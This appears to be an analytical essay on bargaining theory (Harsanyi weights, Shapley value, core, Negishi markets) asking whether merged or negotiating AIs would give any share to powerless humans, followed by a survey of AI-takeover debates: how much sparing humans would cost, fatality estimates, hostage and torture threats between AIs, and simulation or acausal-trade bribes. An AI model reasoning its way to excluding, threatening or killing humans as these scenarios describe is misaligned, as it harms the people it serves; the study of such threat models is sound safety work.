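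Bargaining theory does not predict whether AIs would use tie-breakers that favor outsiders. Efficiency is a reason for the AIs to avoid waste only among themselves, and they lose nothing whether they leave the land alone or ruin it.

### Merging by lexicographic rules and lotteries

Participants in online discussions of Dai's proposal have suggested a way of merging that could reach every efficient outcome. A weighted sum can pick out the corners of the frontier. For other points, the merged AI could have a ranked (lexicographic) list of goals, such as maximising the sum of two utilities and breaking ties in favour of one of them. The AIs could also choose at random which goal or list of goals the merged AI should have.

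One participant objected that the ranked lists are unnecessary because a lottery between the corners of a flat face can produce any point on it. Another replied that a frontier can bend smoothly from a flat part into a curved part. The point where they meet isn't a corner, so a single weighted sum cannot separate it from the rest of the flat part. Both agreed that this hardly matters when the number of options is finite, which fits what Che and colleagues prove about sets with flat faces.

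Random choice makes it harder to say what a party's weight is. In the earlier case, where human utility is x and consent is worth 0.03, the agreement gives humans 0.015. The AIs could deliver this as a lottery. With a probability of 1.5%, the merged AI would give humans a weight above 1 and hand them everything. Otherwise it would give them a weight below 1, possibly zero, and hand them nothing. Humans would have bargained for and won a positive share, but the merged AI would probably not care about them at all.

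A curved goal would avoid the lottery. The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* observes that a social welfare function that multiplies utilities, instead of adding them, can select any point on a straight frontier. A merged AI that maximised the Nash product would give humans 0.015 without further instructions. But its goal would no longer be the weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem derives, and it would have no fixed weight on human utility, because the rate at which it trades one party's utility for another's changes with how much each has.

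### Whom Harsanyi's theorem covers

Harsanyi's theorem might seem to offer the powerless some protection, since it is about groups that respect the preferences of their members. How much it offers depends on the form of the Pareto condition. Nascimento distinguishes three:

- Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. The group's utility is then a weighted sum, but the weights can be anything, including negative numbers.
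- Semistrong Pareto: if every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group. Weights of zero or more then suffice.
- Strong Pareto: in addition, if at least one of those members strictly prefers the option, so does the group. The weights can then all be positive.

Under the strong condition, a merged AI that covered humans would have to prefer leaving them the useless strip of land to ruining it. Combined with the rest of Harsanyi's assumptions, this commits the AI to more than breaking ties in their favour, because an agent that maximises expected utility and cares about a party's interests at all will accept some small enough risk to its other goals for their sake. Che and colleagues attribute this to the continuity assumption, which requires preferences to persist when the parties' utilities change slightly and so rules out weights that are infinitely smaller than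 others. In the square-root example, a merged AI that covered humans under the strong condition would therefore have to give them at least some of the resources it could use itself.

But the theorem does not determine who is a member. If the AIs apply the strong condition only to each other, they all get positive weights and everyone else is left out of the sum. Someone could include humans or animals for moral reasons, but the theorem gives self-interested negotiators no reason to do so.

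The strong condition also has to hold exactly to guarantee the powerless even a small positive weight. Nascimento's relaxed version lets the group rank the unanimously preferred option slightly lower, as long as the difference stays below a chosen limit. A merged AI that ignored humans completely would satisfy this version however small the limit was. If all the AIs and humans found one option at least as good as another, the merged AI would never rank the first one lower. At worst it would be indifferent, which the relaxed version allows.

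### Weights in a market

Parties can reach an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities without negotiating a joint goal. Negishi proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive market produces such an outcome. Each consumer's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from a little more money. The rich usually gain less utility from an extra dollar than the poor do, so the rich get more weight.

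Negishi's proof starts from arbitrary weights and finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum, along with the prices that go with it. He then compares what each consumer would spend at those prices with the consumer's income. Consumers who would spend less than their income get more weight, and those who would spend more get less. He shows that for some set of weights everyone's budget balances, and the allocation for those weights is the market equilibrium.

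With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice the money. The marginal utility of income is 1 divided by wealth, and each person's weight is their share of total wealth. If AIs owned 99% of everything and humans 1%, the market would maximise a sum of utilities with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. A person with no wealth would have a weight of exactly zero.

Other utility functions give different weights for the same distribution of wealth. If everyone's utility were the square root of what they consumed, humans with 1% of the wealth would have about a tenth of the AIs' weight. If everyone's utility were the amount they consumed, an extra dollar would be worth the same to all, so humans would have the same weight as the AIs, however small their share. As in the bargaining example, only a party's share reliably indicates how well it does.

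Negishi assumes that everyone starts out owning something, so his theorem does not itself give any consumer zero weight. Animals and people not yet born do not meet this assumption. Living people own things, and in his model their wealth gives them weight even if the AIs do not need their consent. But the model takes ownership as given. If the AIs could seize human property without any loss to themselves, e would be zero in the bargaining example and the wealth would not protect its owners.

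### Weights that change after the deal

A weight can also change after the parties have agreed on it, because an efficient machine favours those whose beliefs prove more accurate. Critch and Russell give the rule for the new weights:

new weight = starting weight × the probability the party's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed

In Critch's cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the robot sees red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour, because she thought red was nine times as likely as Bob did. Giving her the whole cake, which she values at 30, then scores 9 × 30 = 270. Giving each of them half, which each values at 20, scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200. Critch and Russell describe this shift in weight as a way of settling a bet.

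Humans might do badly in such a bet with advanced AIs. Suppose humans start with a weight of 0.2 to the AIs' 1, and the AIs assign each new observation twice the probability that humans do. After ten observations, the human weight is about 0.0002. A single observation that humans had considered impossible can reduce it to exactly zero. Humans could avoid this loss by adopting the AIs' forecasts before the deal, since the rule applies only to disagreements that remain after each side knows what the other believes. However, if their weight is already zero, even accurate forecasts can't raise it.

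## Do other bargaining rules give something to a party that adds nothing?

When two parties bargain, the only alternative to a deal is no deal. With three or more, some of them can also make a deal that leaves out the others. Cooperative game theory calls such a group a coalition, and describes a negotiation by listing the total each coalition could produce on its own. Different rules use this list to calculate what each party gets.

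Suppose two AIs can produce 10 units together and nothing apart. A group of humans produces nothing alone and adds nothing to what one or both AIs can produce, so it is a null player. The two best-known rules, the Shapley value and the core, give the humans nothing, but for different reasons.

### The Shapley value

Shapley proposed in 1953 that each player should get the average of what it adds to the group's total. If the players join the group one at a time, a player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the total rises when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible joining order.

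In the example, whichever AI joins after the other raises the total from 0 to 10. Each AI does this in half of the orders, so each gets 5. The humans never raise the total, so they get 0. If they could raise the AIs' joint output from 10 to 12, they would add 2 whenever they joined last. This happens in a third of the orders, so they would get about 0.67.

Shapley showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which de Clippel and Serrano (2005) list:

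- efficiency: the players divide the whole total;
- anonymity: a player's payoff does not depend on its name;
- additivity: if the players combine two games into one, each gets the sum of its payoffs from the two;
- null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

The last axiom sets the humans' payoff at zero by assumption. The other three would allow many rules, including an equal split of the 10 units among all three players. It is therefore circular to cite the Shapley value as evidence that AIs would give the powerless nothing, unless there is a separate reason to expect AIs to bargain that way.

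*Bargaining and Value*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, analyses a model that offers such a reason. A random player proposes a division, which takes effect if everyone accepts it. If someone refuses, the players usually try again, but there is a small chance that the proposer drops out with nothing and the rest carry on. On average, the players end up with their Shapley values. If the humans proposed a share for themselves, the AIs would lose nothing by refusing, because only the humans might drop out and the AIs can produce all 10 units without them. If an AI proposed to give the humans nothing, the humans would have no better offer to wait for.

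De Clippel and Serrano point out that Shapley's result also assumes no externalities, meaning that what a coalition can get does not depend on what outsiders do. AIs competing for the same land or energy would not meet this condition.

### The core

The core is the set of outcomes in which no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving. Suppose the humans in the example received 1 unit, leaving 9 for the AIs. The AIs could make their own deal, produce 10, and split it so that both are better off. The same is true for any positive amount given to the humans, so every outcome in the core gives them zero. This result doesn't depend on an axiom about null players. It assumes only that the AIs need neither the humans' help nor their consent.

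The core can also give nothing to useful parties. Suppose an AI needs help from either of two countries to produce 1 unit. Neither country is a null player, since each would add 1 if the AI had no other helper. The Shapley value gives the AI two thirds and each country a sixth. In the core the AI gets everything, because if one country held out for a share, the AI and the other country could do better without it. The countries could avoid this by negotiating as one, since the AI would then need their joint consent.

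The core is sometimes empty, in which case it gives no prediction. For example, if any two of three AIs could take everything by shutting out the third, then under every division some pair could get more by doing so.

### Shafer's economy

In 1980 the economist Wayne Shafer published an example in which a person who owns nothing nevertheless receives a share. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, restate it. There are three people and two goods, x and y. Person 1 owns one unit of x, person 2 owns one unit of y, and person 0 owns nothing. Person 0 doesn't care about the mix of goods and has a utility of x/2 + y/2. The other two prefer balanced bundles, and each has a utility of:

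[½x^ρ + ½y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a stronger preference for balance. With ρ at ½, person 1 gets a utility of only ¼ from a whole unit of x. If persons 1 and 2 swap half a unit each, both their utilities rise to ½.

To find the Shapley value, one needs the highest total utility that each coalition can produce from the goods its members own:

| Coalition | Best use of its goods | Total utility |
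|---|---|---|
| 0 | It has none | 0 |
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | The owner keeps the unit | ¼ |
| 0 and 1, or 0 and 2 | Person 0 consumes the unit | ½ |
| 1 and 2 | Each consumes half a unit of each good | 1 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | Everyone consumes the two goods in equal amounts | 1 |

Person 0 adds ¼ when joining second and nothing when joining first or last. The average is 1/12. The other two split the rest, which gives them 11/24 each. The three people can reach exactly these utilities if person 0 consumes 1/12 of a unit of each good and the others consume 11/24 of each. The result agrees with Scafuri and Yannelis's formula, which for this version of person 0's utility is:

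person 0's share = ⅓ × [½ − (½)^(1/ρ)]

The share approaches 1/6 as ρ approaches 0, and disappears as ρ approaches 1.

Persons 1 and 2 each get 1/24 less than they would by trading on their own. Scafuri and Yannelis note that persons 1 and 2 can together block the allocation, so it is not in the core.

### Why the talent for enjoying things counts

The example relies on an extension of the Shapley value to games in which players cannot transfer utility to one another. The extension requires comparing different players' utilities, which Shapley defended in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), arguing that bargaining tests how badly people want things as well as what they want. Each player's utility is multiplied by a weight, and the Shapley value is calculated as if the players could transfer weighted utility to each other. The result counts as a solution if the players could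 reach it without any transfers.

In the imaginary game, person 1 gives the unit of x to person 0. The unit then yields a utility of ½ instead of ¼, and person 0 transfers some of the gain back. In the actual economy, person 0 has nothing to give in return, so person 1 would lose the unit. Person 0 contributes a better "utility producing technology", as Scafuri and Yannelis put it. AIs that felt no concern for humans would have no reason to reward them for getting more enjoyment from the same goods.

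The calculation above gave all three people a weight of 1. If person 0's weight is ½ or less, a unit of x is worth no more when person 0 has it than when person 1 does, so person 0 adds nothing to any coalition. Scafuri and Yannelis then add a person 3, who is identical to person 0 but has a positive weight below ½. Person 0 still gets 1/12 of each good, but person 3 gets nothing. They conclude that this example casts doubt on treating the weights as meaningful comparisons of utility.

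The original three-person economy has a second solution, in which person 0 has a small positive weight but receives nothing, and the other two get ½ each. Shapley's method therefore allows person 0 a share but does not guarantee one.

### Roth's criticism and Aumann's reply

The economist Alvin Roth attacked the method in the same year as Shafer. His *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (1980) presented games whose solutions he found highly counterintuitive and apparently inconsistent with rational play. In his best-known example, players P and Q can team up and get ½ each. If either teams up with R instead, that player gets only p, which is less than ½, and R gets 1 − p. P and Q each do best with the other, so Roth expected them to team up and leave R with nothing. But every pair's payoffs add up to 1, and the method treats each pair as if it could redistribute that total. It therefore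 gives all three players ⅓, which they can reach by drawing lots over which pair forms.

The game theorist Robert Aumann defended the method in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985), replying that P cannot count on Q to turn R down. If p is 0.49, P loses only 0.01 by accepting R's offer, but gets nothing if it refuses and Q accepts. P should therefore take the offer if it sees more than a 2% chance of being left out. This argument is good when p is close to ½ but fails when p is zero, because P then gains nothing from teaming up with R, yet the method still gives R ⅓. Even where the argument works, R gains from having something to offer, so it does not help a party that has nothing.

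Part of the disagreement was about the method's purpose. In *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1983), Aumann treats the method's result as a "reasonable compromise" that a group or an arbitrator might choose, which need not be stable in the way a core outcome is. He also accepts that a game can have several such compromises, much as different laws can apply to the same case. On this view, an arbitrator might sensibly award Shafer's allocation, but there is no reason to expect persons 1 and 2 to choose it themselves.

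Aumann's axioms do not guarantee null players anything either. If a project needs only a particular coalition's agreement, then under his unanimity axiom the coalition's members split the proceeds equally and outsiders get nothing. Yet he allows only positive weights, partly because he found the meaning of zero weights "murky". A null player in his theory therefore has a positive weight but can still receive nothing.

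An older rule of Harsanyi's avoids the problem. Roth had criticised Harsanyi's approach too, but *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* (Hart, 1985) computes Harsanyi's solution for the Roth and Shafer examples and finds that the difficulties "disappear". Under this rule, each coalition gives its members equal bonuses, measured in weighted utility, on top of what smaller coalitions have given them. The coalition must be able to deliver the resulting payoffs from its own resources.

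With equal weights in Shafer's economy, persons 0 and 1 can't gain a bonus by trading with each other, because anything person 0 received would push person 1 below the ¼ that person 1 can get alone. Persons 1 and 2 can each gain a bonus of ¼ by trading, which takes each of them to ½ and uses up the total, so person 0 gets nothing. In Roth's game, R gets 2p/3, which is zero when R has nothing to offer and approaches ⅓ as R's offer becomes nearly as good as the alternative.

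### Rules that drop the null-player axiom

Other theorists deliberately give a share to null players, the parties that add nothing. Critics of the null-player axiom, which gives these players zero, object that it would justify excluding unemployed people from social security, and that need or membership of a community can also be grounds for a share. The egalitarian Shapley values therefore divide part of the total equally and the rest by the Shapley value. The solidarity value, which Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik introduced in 1994, gives each player who joins a group the average marginal contribution of everyone in it at that point, instead of the player's own.

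In the example with 10 units, the humans join last in a third of the orders. The total would then fall by 10 if either AI left and by nothing if the humans left, which averages to about 6.67 across the three parties. The humans get a third of that, or about 2.22.

| Rule | Each AI gets | The humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 0 |
| Core | Any split of the 10 units | 0 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, with a tenth of the total divided equally | 4.83 | 0.33 |
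| Solidarity value | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Equal division | 3.33 | 3.33 |

One can defend these rules as fair, but to predict that AIs would follow them, one must also explain how bargaining could lead to them. In his reply to Roth, *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games Without Side Payments"* (1980), Harsanyi recommended modelling the bargaining process. Such models exist for both kinds of rule, and they show where the null player's share comes from.

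A small change to Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure produces the egalitarian Shapley values. A refusal now has some chance of ending the talks for everyone, which leaves nobody with anything. This in effect gives the humans a veto that works some of the time, because their refusal can make the AIs lose all 10 units even though the AIs need nothing from them.

In *Random Marginal and Random Removal values*, Calvo Ramón obtains the solidarity value from another variant, in which a breakdown can remove any player at random. If it removes the humans, the AIs get 5 each. If it removes either AI, the other can produce nothing. Each AI therefore expects about 1.67 from a breakdown, and the humans expect nothing. An agreement saves the remaining 6.67, and an equal split of that gives the humans 2.22.

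### Why would self-interested AIs accept such a rule?

The solidarity value gives each AI 1.11 units less than the Shapley value does. The AIs could keep those units by meeting without the humans, or by choosing a procedure in which a human refusal has no effect on the AIs. The argument that the humans get nothing in the core therefore also applies to the choice of rule.

The AIs might still agree to give a share to a party that adds nothing, as insurance. Suppose three AIs know that one of them will soon become useless, but not which, and that the other two will be able to produce 10 units. Under the Shapley value, each has a two-thirds chance of getting 5 units and a one-third chance of getting nothing. Under equal division, each is certain to get 3.33, the same average. AIs that disliked risk would prefer equal division, provided they could bind themselves to it before finding out which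 one would become useless. This would protect AIs that are useful now but might not be later. It would not protect animals, or humans who had already become useless, because they would have nothing to contribute to the scheme.

The AIs might also be unsure whether the humans add nothing. If there is a 1% chance that the project will need human consent, the humans are no longer a null player. Additivity gives them 1% of the 3.33 units they would get if their consent were certain to be needed, or about 0.03 units. However, the AIs would have a reason to delay the talks until they knew whether they needed consent, because there is a 99% chance that they would then give the humans nothing.

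Failing that, a government or court would have to impose the rule, and it would need a way to penalise AIs that disobeyed.

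## Can the powerless count because a negotiator cares about them?

If one of the AIs already wanted humans to do well, nobody would have to impose a rule on the AIs. Human welfare would have indirect weight in the merged utility function because it would be part of that AI's own utility.

Suppose that A and B merge with a weight of 0.5 each. B cares only about its own projects, while A's utility is the value of its projects plus 0.002 times human welfare. The merged utility function is then:

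U = 0.5 × (A's projects + 0.002 × human welfare) + 0.5 × B's projects

Human welfare has an indirect weight of 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.001. Humans would have this weight even if they had nothing to bargain with, but its size depends on how well A bargains. If A could secure a weight of only 0.1, the indirect weight would fall to 0.0002, and if the other AIs could exclude A from the deal, it would be zero.

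When several AIs care about humans, their contributions add up. An AI that wanted humans to do badly would make a negative contribution. If B gave human welfare a weight of −0.002, it would exactly cancel A's concern.

### What would it cost to spare people?

Suppose that humans need a fraction c of all resources to survive, and that their welfare is 1 if they get it and 0 if they don't. Suppose also that A and B have found projects that suit them both, so each gets a utility of 1 from using all the resources and proportionally less from using fewer. Sparing humans then lowers the merged utility by c and raises it by the humans' indirect weight, so the merged AI will spare them only if that weight is at least c. With a weight of 0.001, humans survive if they need a ten-thousandth of the resources and die if they need a hundredth.

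Most published estimates of c are far below 0.001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), calculates that Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. Ryan Greenblatt expects AIs to lose more from delay. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping humans physically alive would slow the AIs' industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads (computer emulations of their brains) might take about a trillionth.

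Delay shrinks the reachable universe, because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million if alien civilisations are also expanding.

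Even a short delay would matter to some AIs. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would lose about 0.4% of everything it hoped to gain by starting a month late, which is more than an indirect weight of 0.001 could justify. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would also have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to make deals with humans.

Sparing people could also require a large sacrifice during a conflict. If killing them raised the AIs' chance of winning everything by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up 1% of everything in expectation. Greenblatt therefore thinks very slight concern could protect people from industrial expansion but would probably do little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself.

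| Cost of sparing people | c | Smallest concern A must have, if its weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running them as uploads | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000000002 |
| Keeping them physically alive, with little delay | 0.000000001 | 0.000000002 |
| A year's delay while aliens are also expanding | 0.00000001 | 0.00000002 |
| A month's delay, if the AIs discount the future by 5% a year | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| One percentage point off the chance of victory | 0.01 | 0.02 |

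A's concern of 0.002 is enough in the first three cases and too little in the other two.

Rivalry between AIs can also increase what each gives up by sparing humans. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says he considers such rivalry the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If all the AIs delayed their expansion by a few days, they would lose almost nothing in total, but an AI that waited alone might lose a large part of its share. Each might therefore destroy the human habitat even if all of them would have preferred to keep it.

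A merger would remove this danger, because AIs with a single goal have no reason to race each other. Humans would still have to survive until the merger, and AIs that stayed outside it could keep the race going.

### Would misaligned AIs care even slightly?

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ seriously from what its developers intended. Christiano and Greenblatt think such an AI might well care about humans a little. Soares and Yudkowsky think this is unlikely, or that the AI would care about us in a way that did us no good.

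In his comment, Christiano estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing us, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he says people would spend much more on all sorts of things, including the environment and respect for gods they doubt exist. He suspects that most minds have messy preferences, as humans do. He thinks nobody understands AI psychology well enough to be confident that an AI would care nothing for the civilisation that created it.

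Yudkowsky replies that being able to give something up easily does not make anyone want to give it up. Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, and $77 was about the same fraction of his wealth as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output, but he would not give $77 to a stranger who asked for it. Even if he gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he could make fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more ways than that to spend $77. An AI would likewise have many other uses for the resources humans need, so the small amount involved does not by itself give it a reason to choose humans.

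However, Christiano's argument does not require a random choice. Humans created the AIs, supplied their training data and would have dealt with them, so they are more likely to figure in the AIs' preferences than an arbitrary object. It is therefore plausible that the AIs would care about what happens to humans, but they might not be benevolent, because the same contact could also lead them to dislike humans.

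Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI could use the energy of both the Sun and the biosphere, so the Sun's much larger supply would not protect the biosphere. The AI would also have a reason to remove humans, who had built one superintelligence and might build a competitor. A commenter replies that it could stop humans from building a competitor by assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, using well under a trillionth of its resources. But a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to spend even that much of its resources on guards.

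Soares thinks that making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. His comparison with horses also shows that slight concern can preserve a species in much smaller numbers. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and horses survive because some people like having them around, which gives them indirect weight in the terms used here.

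In estimates he calls very speculative, Greenblatt gives perhaps an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He puts the chance that this motivation would exist and be enough to keep humans alive at about 70%. Even so, he expects a takeover to kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. A commenter on his notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens.

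Greenblatt also weakens the analogy with human spending by observing that people and organisations rarely do well at pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because organising it takes too much effort. AIs engaged in a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, but he allows that they could care slightly about humans and never act on it. Experiments on how people treat a third party who has no say can't settle the matter either, because AIs acquire their goals differently.

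Christiano and Greenblatt have the stronger case on how much an AI would have to give up to act on such concern. All four are guessing about whether an AI would have the concern at all, since nobody has built these minds. Soares himself thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubts that it would care about us.

### Concern for a distorted version of human welfare

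The formula for indirect weight assumes that A cares about human welfare as humans understand it. A might instead put its 0.002 on something different that it considers human welfare. The merged AI would then spend resources on that, and a larger indirect weight could leave humans worse off.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the idea that an AI with some human-like values has the full set of human values at a low weight. One preference can distort another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause agonising deaths, if they had the technology. Likewise, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might first edit them to suit its other preferences.

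Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI could try to give people what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards, and so destroy humanity as soon as someone wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that AIs would not develop such concern in the first place.

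These examples are less worrying if the AI also cares what people think of its help. People could tell it that they did not want to be edited, and it could stop. Leaving people alone is also a simpler aim than giving them an ideal life, and it is most of what Matolcsi asks for. Even so, the outcome could be one that few people would choose. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads. He counts an upload as a death unless the person consented to it or would accept it on reflection.

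### Hostile AIs and hostages

An AI could also want to harm people. Humans feature prominently in its training, and Greenblatt thinks this might leave it with strange preferences about them. He gives about an 8% chance that such motives would cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction. If such an AI made humans' total indirect weight negative, they would be worse off than with a weight of zero. At a weight of −0.001, the merged AI would give up as much as a thousandth of its resources to lower human welfare by 1.

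An AI that cared nothing about humans might still threaten them to extract something from an AI that did care. Suppose that A and B have not yet merged and can make transfers to each other. If talks fail, B takes over the Earth, which kills everyone. B gains a billionth, and A loses the 0.002 that human survival is worth to it. If they agree to spare humans, A avoids its loss and B forgoes its billionth. The Nash solution splits the net gain equally, so A gives B about 0.001, a million times what the Earth is worth to B.

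B's threat is credible because carrying it out would leave B slightly better off. A could try to commit to giving B no more than about a billionth, just enough to make up for the gain B gives up. But if B had already committed to demanding more, humans would die even though both AIs would have preferred a deal.

B could extract more with worse threats. If B could commit to torturing people, lowering their welfare from 1 to −10, A would stand to lose 0.022 instead of 0.002. A would then concede about 0.011, minus half of whatever B would lose by carrying out the torture. Greenblatt mentions such threats as one way people could suffer a fate worse than death. People would be safer from these threats if no negotiator cared about them, but they would then have no protection against B taking over the Earth.

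### An aligned AI at the table

Some people may still control an AI that does what they want. Suppose a third AI, C, is aligned with humans in this sense and cares only about human welfare. C is much weaker than A and B and gets a weight of only 0.01 in the merged utility function. Human welfare therefore gets an indirect weight of 0.01 through C, about ten times what it gets from A's slight concern, even though A has roughly fifty times C's bargaining weight.

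A commenter on Soares's post suggests that several AIs could divide the gains from dismantling the biosphere and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another replies that AIs could trade with humans too, especially if humans had AI tools of their own. C would be such a tool. It could refuse a deal that left people out, but the other AIs would have to accommodate it only if they needed something it controlled.

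An AI like C would also be unusually vulnerable to hostage-taking. A would lose 0.002 if humans died, but C would lose everything it cared about. C might hand over all it had to prevent that, including the assets that gave it a place in the talks.

C protects only those its controllers want it to protect. If it answered to one company or government, everyone else would depend on how much that group cared about them. If C's goal put 0.05 on animal welfare, animals would get an indirect weight of 0.0005. They would get no weight through C if its controllers did not care about animals at all.

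### Payment from aliens and simulators

The AIs could also spare people because someone outside the negotiation would pay for it. Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens who wanted them. Suppose storage took a trillionth of the AI's resources and gave it a 1% chance of a sale worth a billionth of them. The expected payment would be ten times what the AI spent. But the people whose brains were scanned would still be dead, and the buyers would decide what happened to the scans.

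A stranger proposal relies on payers whom the AI can never meet. Rolf Nelson suggested a version of it on a mailing list in 2007, and Matolcsi describes it in detail. It has four steps:

1. A civilisation that has built an aligned superintelligence, and now controls much of its universe, simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI.
2. If a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does.
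3. If it spares the humans, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
4. A misaligned AI in the real world can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it spares the humans in case it is.

Suppose that a real AI gives up one planet by leaving Earth to humans, that simulators would give a simulated AI ten planets for sparing them, and that the AI values each planet equally. If q is the probability that it is in a simulation, sparing humans gains it an expected 10q planets and loses it an expected 1 − q. It should spare them if q is more than 1/11. Matolcsi admits that the AI could lose much more than one planet through delay, in which case the simulators would have to offer more.

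The humans in the real world still have no leverage. Any leverage belongs to the simulators, because the AI values human survival for the reward it expects from them. Despite his title, Matolcsi says no trick is involved, because people in more successful worlds really would reward AIs for saving people in less successful ones. He treats this as equivalent to acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate or affect each other each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate.

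In the usual version, the payers live in other branches of a quantum multiverse. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch, so there may be branches in which humans solved alignment. Let p be the share of branches in which they did, weighted by quantum probability, and let f be the fraction of their resources they would spend on rescuing the others. If p is small, the trade is worthwhile for the AIs only if:

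f × p ≥ c

If survivors would spend a thousandth of their resources and c is a billionth, p has to be at least one in a million.

Soares argues, in comments on Matolcsi's post and in earlier remarks quoted there, that p could be far smaller. The outcome may already be nearly certain, even though we don't know which way it will go, so giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of branches. If success would have taken 75 more lucky quantum events, each with even odds, survivors would have a share of 2⁻⁷⁵, and everything they owned would not buy a single star for the others. Soares says he chose 75 as the threshold for buying a star, not as his estimate of our chances.

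Matolcsi replies that the payers need not come from branches that split off recently. Small accidents over several decades would change who was born and what they did. Soares agrees that 75 such events would very likely be enough if they could start fifty years ago, but he thinks survivors from branches that split off earlier would have less connection to us and many more lost populations to rescue.

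Soares also objects that the survivors would face competition. AIs in other branches could offer the same AI something it wanted in return for pursuing their goals instead of sparing humans. The survivors would have to guess what the AI valued, since one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. They might also decide that the resources would do more good in their own branch. Matolcsi answers that they could learn what such AIs tend to want by simulating how they are built, and that a small minority could make the trade even if most people preferred to use the resources for something else. He promises to be part of that minority if he gets the chance, but a commenter doubts that anyone alive today can bind their future self to that promise.

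Another commenter argues from standard bargaining theory that running simulations should not get humans better terms. If humans have a small chance of winning a conflict, they can expect a share of resources about equal to that chance. Running more simulations doesn't change their chance or what they can offer, and an AI that won could run its own simulations to cancel out theirs. Greenblatt accepts much of this in the same discussion, but replies that a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep people alive.

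The AI must also be willing to make the trade. Christiano thinks that even weak versions of such reasoning could make an AI care very slightly about whatever matters greatly to an evolved civilisation. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that AIs which reason acausally will not necessarily acquire more resources than others, so competition may not favour them. Simulations might also influence an AI that considers only the direct consequences of its actions, since it could be inside one. Matolcsi concedes that the AI might dismiss this possibility, or imagine so many possible simulators with different wishes that it ignores them all.

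## How do people treat a third party who has no say?

Nobody can yet observe whether advanced AIs would care about outsiders, but economists and psychologists have often studied how people divide money when someone affected has no say. Many people care at least a little about others, so these experiments can show how much of that concern remains when the people deciding must also agree with each other.

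### Ultimatum and dictator games

Most of this research builds on the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, report that proposers offer about 40% on average and that responders often reject offers below 20%. By contrast, a selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

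A generous offer in this game could come from a sense of fairness or from fear of a refusal. The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because one player divides the money and the other has to take whatever the first one gives. Another way to separate the motives is to keep the responder and add a third player who cannot refuse.

### A dummy in the ultimatum game

*Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1993) reports an experiment with 216 students at Tilburg University. A proposer suggested how to divide a sum among three people: the proposer, a responder and a "dummy" who made no decisions. All three got the proposed amounts if the responder accepted, and nothing if the responder refused. The researchers varied how much of the proposal the responder could see before deciding.

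| What the responder could see | What the responder got | What the dummy got |
|---|---|---|
| The whole proposal | About 40 units, a third of the total | About 10 units |
| Only the responder's own share | About a third of the total | Close to the minimum of 5 units |
| Only the dummy's share | Almost nothing | More than the responder |

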